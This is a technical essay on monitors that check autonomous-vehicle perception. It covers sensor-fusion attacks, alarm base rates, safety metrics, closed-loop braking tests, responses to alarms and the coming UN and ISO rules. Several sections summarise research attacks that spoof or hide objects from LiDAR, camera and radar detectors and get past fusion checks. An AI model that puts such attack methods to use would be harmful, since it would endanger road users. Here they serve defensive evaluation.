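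Most defences combine both kinds of limit. The mirror's opacity is a physical fact, but MirrorGuard's software has to find the mirror first. MirrorGuard covers only phantoms that stay in view long enough and mirrors that are large and bright enough to recognise. I therefore trust the physical argument behind MirrorGuard more than its exact detection rate.

Some defences rely on limits that look physical but only reflect the equipment attackers have. These defences need new tests whenever that equipment improves. Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT both assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points. According to *ATLAS*, other researchers have since injected 4,200 with a laser and 16,000 with electromagnetic interference.

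Physical evidence helps only if the monitor can access it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* notes that the points from a jamming attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. A whole sector of random distances might still look suspicious, but the shape of the returning light pulses is more direct evidence. Nagata and colleagues explain that commercial LiDARs usually don't provide that data.

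### Deceiving several sensors together

Sensor fusion can act as a monitor because one sensor may contradict another. Following the majority of sensors protects the car only while most of them are correct, and an attacker can try to deceive several with the same object.

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects by Cao and colleagues that deceived camera and LiDAR together and evaded every fusion-based detector tested. A later study attacked camera, LiDAR and radar with a single object. Both results contradict the assumption that different sensors fail for different reasons. The sensors use different signals, but they all measure the same surface, so its shape can affect all of them. If all three sensors are deceived, a vote among them would not catch the error.

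An attacker could also use a separate false signal for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated this by adding a false car or pedestrian to both the camera image and the LiDAR points in 400 KITTI scenes. The perception software reported the false object in 342 of them, or 85.5%. It reported 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. This attack breaks the assumption that independent errors rarely coincide in place and time. That assumption is reasonable for random faults, but an attacker can make the errors coincide on purpose.

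The experiment is weaker evidence against fusion than its success rate suggests. The results don't include a comparison in which only one sensor had the false object, so it is unclear whether the matching image made any difference. PointPillars, the detector in the experiment, normally uses LiDAR alone and might have detected many of the false objects without the matching image. Khan and Hasan also edited the data directly. On a road, an attacker would have to keep both signals aligned while the car moved, and they left that test to future work.

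### When one deceived sensor is enough

Many attacks on sensor fusion work by falsifying data from only one sensor. *ATLAS* simulated attacks on LoGoNet, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. The attacks changed only the LiDAR data, but they hid the target vehicle from LoGoNet in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the width of the attacked area. For CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, the range was 77% to 100%. Attacks that added false vehicles caused LoGoNet to detect them in 11% to 37% of cases and CenterPoint in 10% to 32%.

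The two networks differ in more than the camera, so the comparison can't isolate the camera's effect. The benchmark also counted a vehicle as hidden unless a reported box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.7, so LoGoNet may sometimes have reported a "hidden" vehicle at a slightly wrong distance, which would still help a planner. But the figures give little support to the assumption that a working camera will correct for an attacked LiDAR.

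In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems on nuScenes with eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance, one sensor at a time. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded object detection and depth estimates. Radar disturbances had much smaller effects, especially on object detection.

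The apparent resistance to radar attacks has a drawback. According to Zhou and colleagues, the systems depend heavily on the camera's dense data and filter the sparse radar points or give them less weight. A false radar signal therefore does little harm, but a correct one can't do much to make up for a bad camera image. Having several sensors doesn't ensure that they can correct each other, because a network may learn to rely mostly on one of them.

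Sometimes a second sensor can't check what the attacker changed. *Safety in Embodied AI* reports a LiDAR attack that compromised all eight perception systems in a study, including those that combined LiDAR with a camera. A camera can confirm that a car is in a certain direction, but it measures distance poorly, so it may not contradict a false LiDAR distance.

Even correct measurements can produce a wrong result if they arrive at the wrong time. The same survey describes an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame reduced a fusion detector's mAP by 88.5%. Fusion relies on data captured by the sensors at the same moment. If the sensors share a clock or data connection, an attack or ordinary fault there can disrupt the timing of all of them.

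### Random errors and chosen ones

In an earlier example, a monitor that never flagged a missed wheelchair user still had an overall recall of 80%, because such misses were rare. If an attacker could cause that kind of miss at will, the monitor's recall on those attacks would be zero.

Detectors that perform better on ordinary data don't necessarily resist attacks better. Among the nine detectors in *ATLAS*, those with higher scores on normal driving data tended to resist hiding attacks better but accept more false vehicles. In the hardest test with a stationary phantom, CenterPoint accepted 32%, while MSF-8f, a stronger detector that uses eight frames, accepted 54%. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had confidence scores above 0.7, so an alarm for low confidence would have missed them.

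*ATLAS* suggests that a common training method may make detectors easier to fool. Developers often copy objects from one LiDAR scene and paste them into another to give the detector more examples. This improves its normal score but may also teach it to accept objects that don't fit their surroundings. The evidence is indirect. Adding a memory of earlier scans to one detector made attacks that hide objects slightly less successful, but attacks that insert false vehicles became more successful in five of six tests. This suggests that remembering the scene isn't enough if the network has learned to accept inserted objects.

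Some attacks resemble natural faults closely enough that the same monitor might catch both. Several of the camera disturbances that Zhou and colleagues tested were forms of blur, which dirt on a lens can also cause. An image-quality monitor could detect blur without determining whether it was deliberate.

Few researchers have tested whether the same monitor can detect both attacks and natural errors. Of the 16 monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues list, four are meant to detect attacks. Only one of those, a traffic-sign monitor that Hacker and colleagues published in 2023, also covers unfamiliar inputs and ordinary errors. It feeds the outputs of several monitors into another model, which predicts whether the sign recognition is wrong. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor can cover all the risks, but their survey doesn't compare how well the traffic-sign monitor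 detects attacks and natural errors.

Mirrors would suit such a test because accidental and deliberate reflections follow the same physical laws. In one of the public city recordings, MirrorGuard passed shop fronts and reflective street furniture without removing anything from the road ahead. Bouferroum and colleagues have not yet tested it specifically on glass façades or wet roads, where most reflections a car meets would be accidental.

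## When is an alarm worth acting on?

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when faulty frames are rare. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. If *b* is the share of frames that are faulty, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

### How often an alarm is right

In the test data for TRIM, the monitor that reads a LiDAR detector's activations, 15.25% of frames were faulty. The table applies the formula to four of the settings Yatbaz and colleagues report.

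| Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of all frames flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.759 | 79% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 68% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 55% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.239 | 28% | 27% |

At 95% recall, an alarm raises the probability that the frame is faulty only from 15% to 18%.

Now suppose that one frame in 10,000 is faulty and that a much better monitor has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 faulty ones and 9,999 correct ones, so about 1% of its alarms are right. At ten frames per second, the car gets about 360 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the share of frames that are faulty.

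Responding to an alarm that is probably false can still make sense. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, *B* the harm that the response prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the response causes if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or B / C > (1 − p) / p.

For TRIM at 95% recall, the benefit of acting must be more than 4.4 times the harm, and in the example with rare faults, about 101 times. Easing off the accelerator might meet that requirement. Emergency braking on a motorway would be much harder to justify, since a car behind may hit the braking car.

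### Why more frames help less than expected

One way to remove false alarms is to wait for three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million (0.01³). The car would get a false alarm about once every 28 hours, and the monitor would still flag 97% of faults that last three frames.

Successive frames show almost the same scene, so a shop window that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms an hour then form about 36 runs with an average length of ten frames, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. A car that responds only to alarms lasting three frames still gets about 29 false alarms an hour, and waiting for the third frame delays its response by 0.2 seconds, in which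 it travels 6 m at 30 m/s.

TRIM's results also suggest that adding frames helps only to a limited extent. With all three sets of activations, extending the input from one frame to eight lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall from 0.826 to 0.774. The AUROC hardly changed beyond two frames.

Alarms come in runs, so counting them frame by frame poorly reflects what a passenger would experience. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts each run as one alarm. Its monitor, RiskMonitor, checks a driving network's planned path rather than its object list, and predicts whether the path will pass within 1 m of another road user.

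The monitor was tested on nuScenes recordings with four planning networks. The better of its two versions caught 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. The recordings last only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could have a true rate of up to 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence.

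### Weighing errors by danger

A missed car on a side street and a missed cyclist in the car's path both make a frame faulty, but only the second is likely to cause a crash. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, developed a score between 0 and 1 that reflects this difference. For a detector without a tracker, it works roughly as follows:

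1. The basic score is the average of two numbers. One is 1 − (missed + false) / real objects. The other is the mean overlap (IoU) of the matched boxes, with stricter demands on nearby objects.
2. The software predicts everyone's position over 1.1 times the car's braking time. A missed object is critical if it would come closer than a safety distance.
3. For each critical miss, the software estimates the speed and severity of a collision. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The worst miss in the frame determines the factor.
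4. Late detection lowers the score further. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds costs nothing, and a delay as long as the braking time reduces the score to zero.

Volk and colleagues raised the recorded speeds in one KITTI scene to put a cyclist on a collision course. A detector found five of the scene's nine objects with no false detections, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 55.6%. Its safety score was 0 because it missed the cyclist.

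The safety score can also reverse a ranking. In a simulated motorway scene, a detector called RRC found only 4% of the objects and YOLOv3 found 23%. Both had very poor safety scores, but RRC's was higher, 0.19 compared with 0.14, because it found more of the objects that mattered.

The factors are judgements, and different ones could change the ranking again. The score also gives every false detection the same weight, although a phantom in the car's lane is more dangerous than one on the pavement. Computing the score requires ground truth, so a car can't do it while driving, but developers could use the score to decide which misses are most important for a monitor to catch.

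How long an error lasts matters too. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated motorway drives in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from perception. When it was gone for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. At ten frames per second, a monitor would have about four frames to prevent that delay.

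The planner can help identify dangerous errors without ground truth. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a hypothetical object to the planner's list at each position in a grid and tests whether the planned action changes. A missed object would matter at the positions where it does. When a car is keeping its speed, these positions form a corridor ahead of it. When the car is already braking as hard as it can, there are no such positions, because an extra object would not make it brake harder.

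To save computation, the study ran a high-resolution detector only on those areas and on the objects responsible for the current action. On three driving datasets, this used 22% to 27% of the pixels and led to the same action as processing the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. A monitor could use the same map to rank its alarms, although the study did not test that. The map also can't correct the detector, so if the high-resolution detector misses a pedestrian too, the car still chooses the wrong action.

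### Does the vehicle crash less?

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless if its alarms come too late or the vehicle's response to them causes other crashes. The decisive test is to run the same vehicle through the same situations with and without the monitor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for such comparisons. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to its alarms.

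Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a detector that finds the runway from a landing aircraft. Together, their monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3. In 1,000 images, they would reject about 100 of the 202 faulty ones, along with 300 that the aircraft could have used. The test used individual images, so it could not measure whether an aircraft would have landed more safely.

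The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes tests that include the machine's behaviour. Cofer and colleagues simulated an aircraft that taxied with the help of a neural network, and their monitors prevented every case in which the network would have steered it off the runway. The survey also cites Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in simulation that tests on recorded data had not revealed.

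Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to the brakes of a simulated car. UniAD, a network that plans directly from camera images, drove the car through 20 dangerous situations, 50 times each. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill, decelerating at no more than 6 m/s². For comparison, the team tested a simple rule that triggered the brakes if the planned path came too close to the predicted path of any object UniAD had detected. The figures are the percentage of runs with a collision.

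| Situation | No monitor | Simple rule | RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object | 36.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Road user from the side | 70.0 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Road user from the front | 85.2 | 81.6 | 55.6 |
| Average | 63.9 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Collisions fell by almost two thirds with RiskMonitor. The simple rule did nearly as well with stationary objects and side traffic, so the learned monitor's main advantage was with oncoming road users. Even there, more than half of the runs ended in a collision, partly because stopping doesn't get a car out of the way.

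These results don't show that the monitor would make ordinary driving safer. Every situation in the simulator was dangerous, so the team could not measure needless stops. A car that braked at the slightest suspicion might also have done well. UniAD's collision rate of 63.9% also left a lot of room for improvement.

The benefit is even less certain for missed objects. On the nuScenes recordings, 11% to 21% of the predicted collisions involved an object that the planning network had not detected. With UniAD and a false-alarm rate of 10%, both versions of RiskMonitor caught few of these collisions. In one simulated crash, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, and the simpler version of RiskMonitor raised no alarm.

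A road test would be more conclusive but would take far longer. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating automated motorway driving could take more than 6.6 billion kilometres. Measuring a small difference between two versions of the same car might take even more driving.

### How much time a response needs

With the speed *v* in m/s, the reaction time *t* and a braking rate *a* in place of road friction, the earlier stopping formula becomes

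distance = v × t + v² / (2a).

A vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 45 + 75 = 120 m to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in four seconds, so the system must detect a stationary hazard at least four seconds before the vehicle would reach it.

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Total | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
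| 10 m/s | 15 m | 8 m | 23 m | 2.3 s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 33 m | 63 m | 3.2 s |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 75 m | 120 m | 4.0 s |

A computer can react in less than 1.5 seconds, but the monitor's decision time adds to the reaction time. ADoPT, which looks for LiDAR points that have no match in earlier frames, took 2.1 seconds to reach a decision. At 30 m/s, that adds 63 m and brings the total stopping distance to 183 m, which is beyond the typical range of a car's LiDAR.

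### Slow down, switch, hand over or stop

Most studies of monitors don't examine the response to an alarm, according to Ferreira and colleagues. The mildest response is to slow down. Going from 30 to 20 m/s nearly halves the stopping distance, and a false alarm delays the trip only slightly. But at a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s², slowing down this much takes five seconds and 125 m. Gentle braking therefore suits lasting conditions, such as fog or a low sun, but is too slow for a pedestrian who may be standing 100 m ahead.

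The planner can also widen its margins by leaving a longer gap or passing parked cars at a greater distance. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that if the detector can't distinguish a car from a truck, the system could report a "vehicle" and let the planner allow for both. This works when the alarm concerns a particular object. TRIM's alarm applies to a whole frame, so it doesn't indicate which side needs more room.

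Another option is to switch to a second channel, such as a backup sensor or a simpler program. The survey describes a controller by Phan and colleagues that does this when a neural network behaves unsafely. This is harder to do for perception because few simple programs can find pedestrians without a neural network. The Clausthal team's LiDAR fallback is one attempt. The second channel also has to run all the time, or starting it will use part of the four seconds.

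Handing control to the driver takes longer. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car that signals its driver to take over normally continues for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. At 30 m/s, it travels 300 m in that time. A handover can therefore work before a known limit, such as the end of a motorway, but is unlikely to help when the detector has just missed a pedestrian. The late warnings in the Tesla inquiry left drivers almost no time.

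A remote operator is too slow for a sudden hazard but can help a vehicle that has already stopped. In Aslam and colleagues' design, an operator in a control centre can change the driving mode, steer the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. False alarms limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. If each vehicle calls once an hour and a call takes three minutes, one operator can handle at most 20 vehicles, and fewer if several call at once.

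Stopping is the last resort, and it isn't always safe. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking on a motorway. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but the car needs working perception to do it. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then mistook the crash for a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m.

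### Alarms that an attacker provokes

A monitor that stops the vehicle gives an attacker a new target. Without the monitor, an attacker who wants to stop a car must make its planner accept a false obstacle. If the car stops whenever its camera and LiDAR disagree, the attacker may only need to disrupt one sensor crudely. They could dazzle the camera, jam the LiDAR or display a pattern that triggers the monitor, without having to imitate a real object.

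An attacker could also use repeated false alarms to prepare a more serious attack. If a fleet operator responds to them by raising the alarm threshold or switching the monitor off, a later attack that hides a pedestrian may go unnoticed. Provoking alarms in many vehicles at once could also overload the remote operators, because staffing is based on the normal rate of calls.

Most of these attacks need a device or object near the road, and they affect only the vehicles that pass it. People can also stop a slow robotaxi by standing in front of it or putting a cone on its bonnet. The monitor therefore adds the most danger at high speed, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash and standing in the road is too risky for the attacker.

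Engineers can reduce the effect by matching the response to the evidence. If the LiDAR loses one sector, the car can slow down and rely on camera and radar there, and brake hard only if another sensor also indicates an obstacle. This makes it harder for an attacker to provoke a stop but easier to hide an obstacle, because the car now needs more evidence before it brakes hard. The right balance depends on where the vehicle operates, since stopping at every doubtful signal is less dangerous for a delivery robot on a pavement than for a truck on a motorway.

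### What standards and laws require

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover much of this subject. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera dazzled by the sun or a detector that never learned to recognise wheelchair users. Manufacturers who follow it are meant to find the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and keep watching for new triggers after the sale.

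ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and covers AI in road vehicles from development to operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither sets a general minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate for a perception monitor.

Aslam and colleagues object that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard on faults in vehicle electronics, assume that requirements are complete. An engineer can require a car to detect pedestrians, but nobody can specify every pattern of pixels a pedestrian may produce.

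The EU's AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. Article 2 exempts AI systems in cars that fall under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must take account of the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, when it writes new vehicle rules. To be approved under a separate EU regulation from 2022, fully automated vehicles must recognise when they are leaving the conditions they were designed for and stop safely if they can't continue.

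The broadest new rules come from the UN. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted identical requirements for automated driving systems under two international agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing more detailed mandatory standards based on the UN text.

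Reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official of the responsible UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027, while the Emirati news agency WAM reported in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that they would take effect in about one month. January is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

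Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and evidence that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. According to WAM, the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules also require "continuous performance monitoring", which means that the manufacturer tracks and reports how its vehicles perform on the road, not that a monitor checks each frame. The published summaries include no limits for missed objects or false alarms.

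The rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they would not cover the Tesla system in the visibility inquiry. For the vehicles they do cover, mandatory recording of safety-relevant data could help investigators establish whether a monitor raised an alarm before a crash and how the vehicle responded. To measure the false-alarm rate, manufacturers would also have to record alarms on drives that ended without incident.
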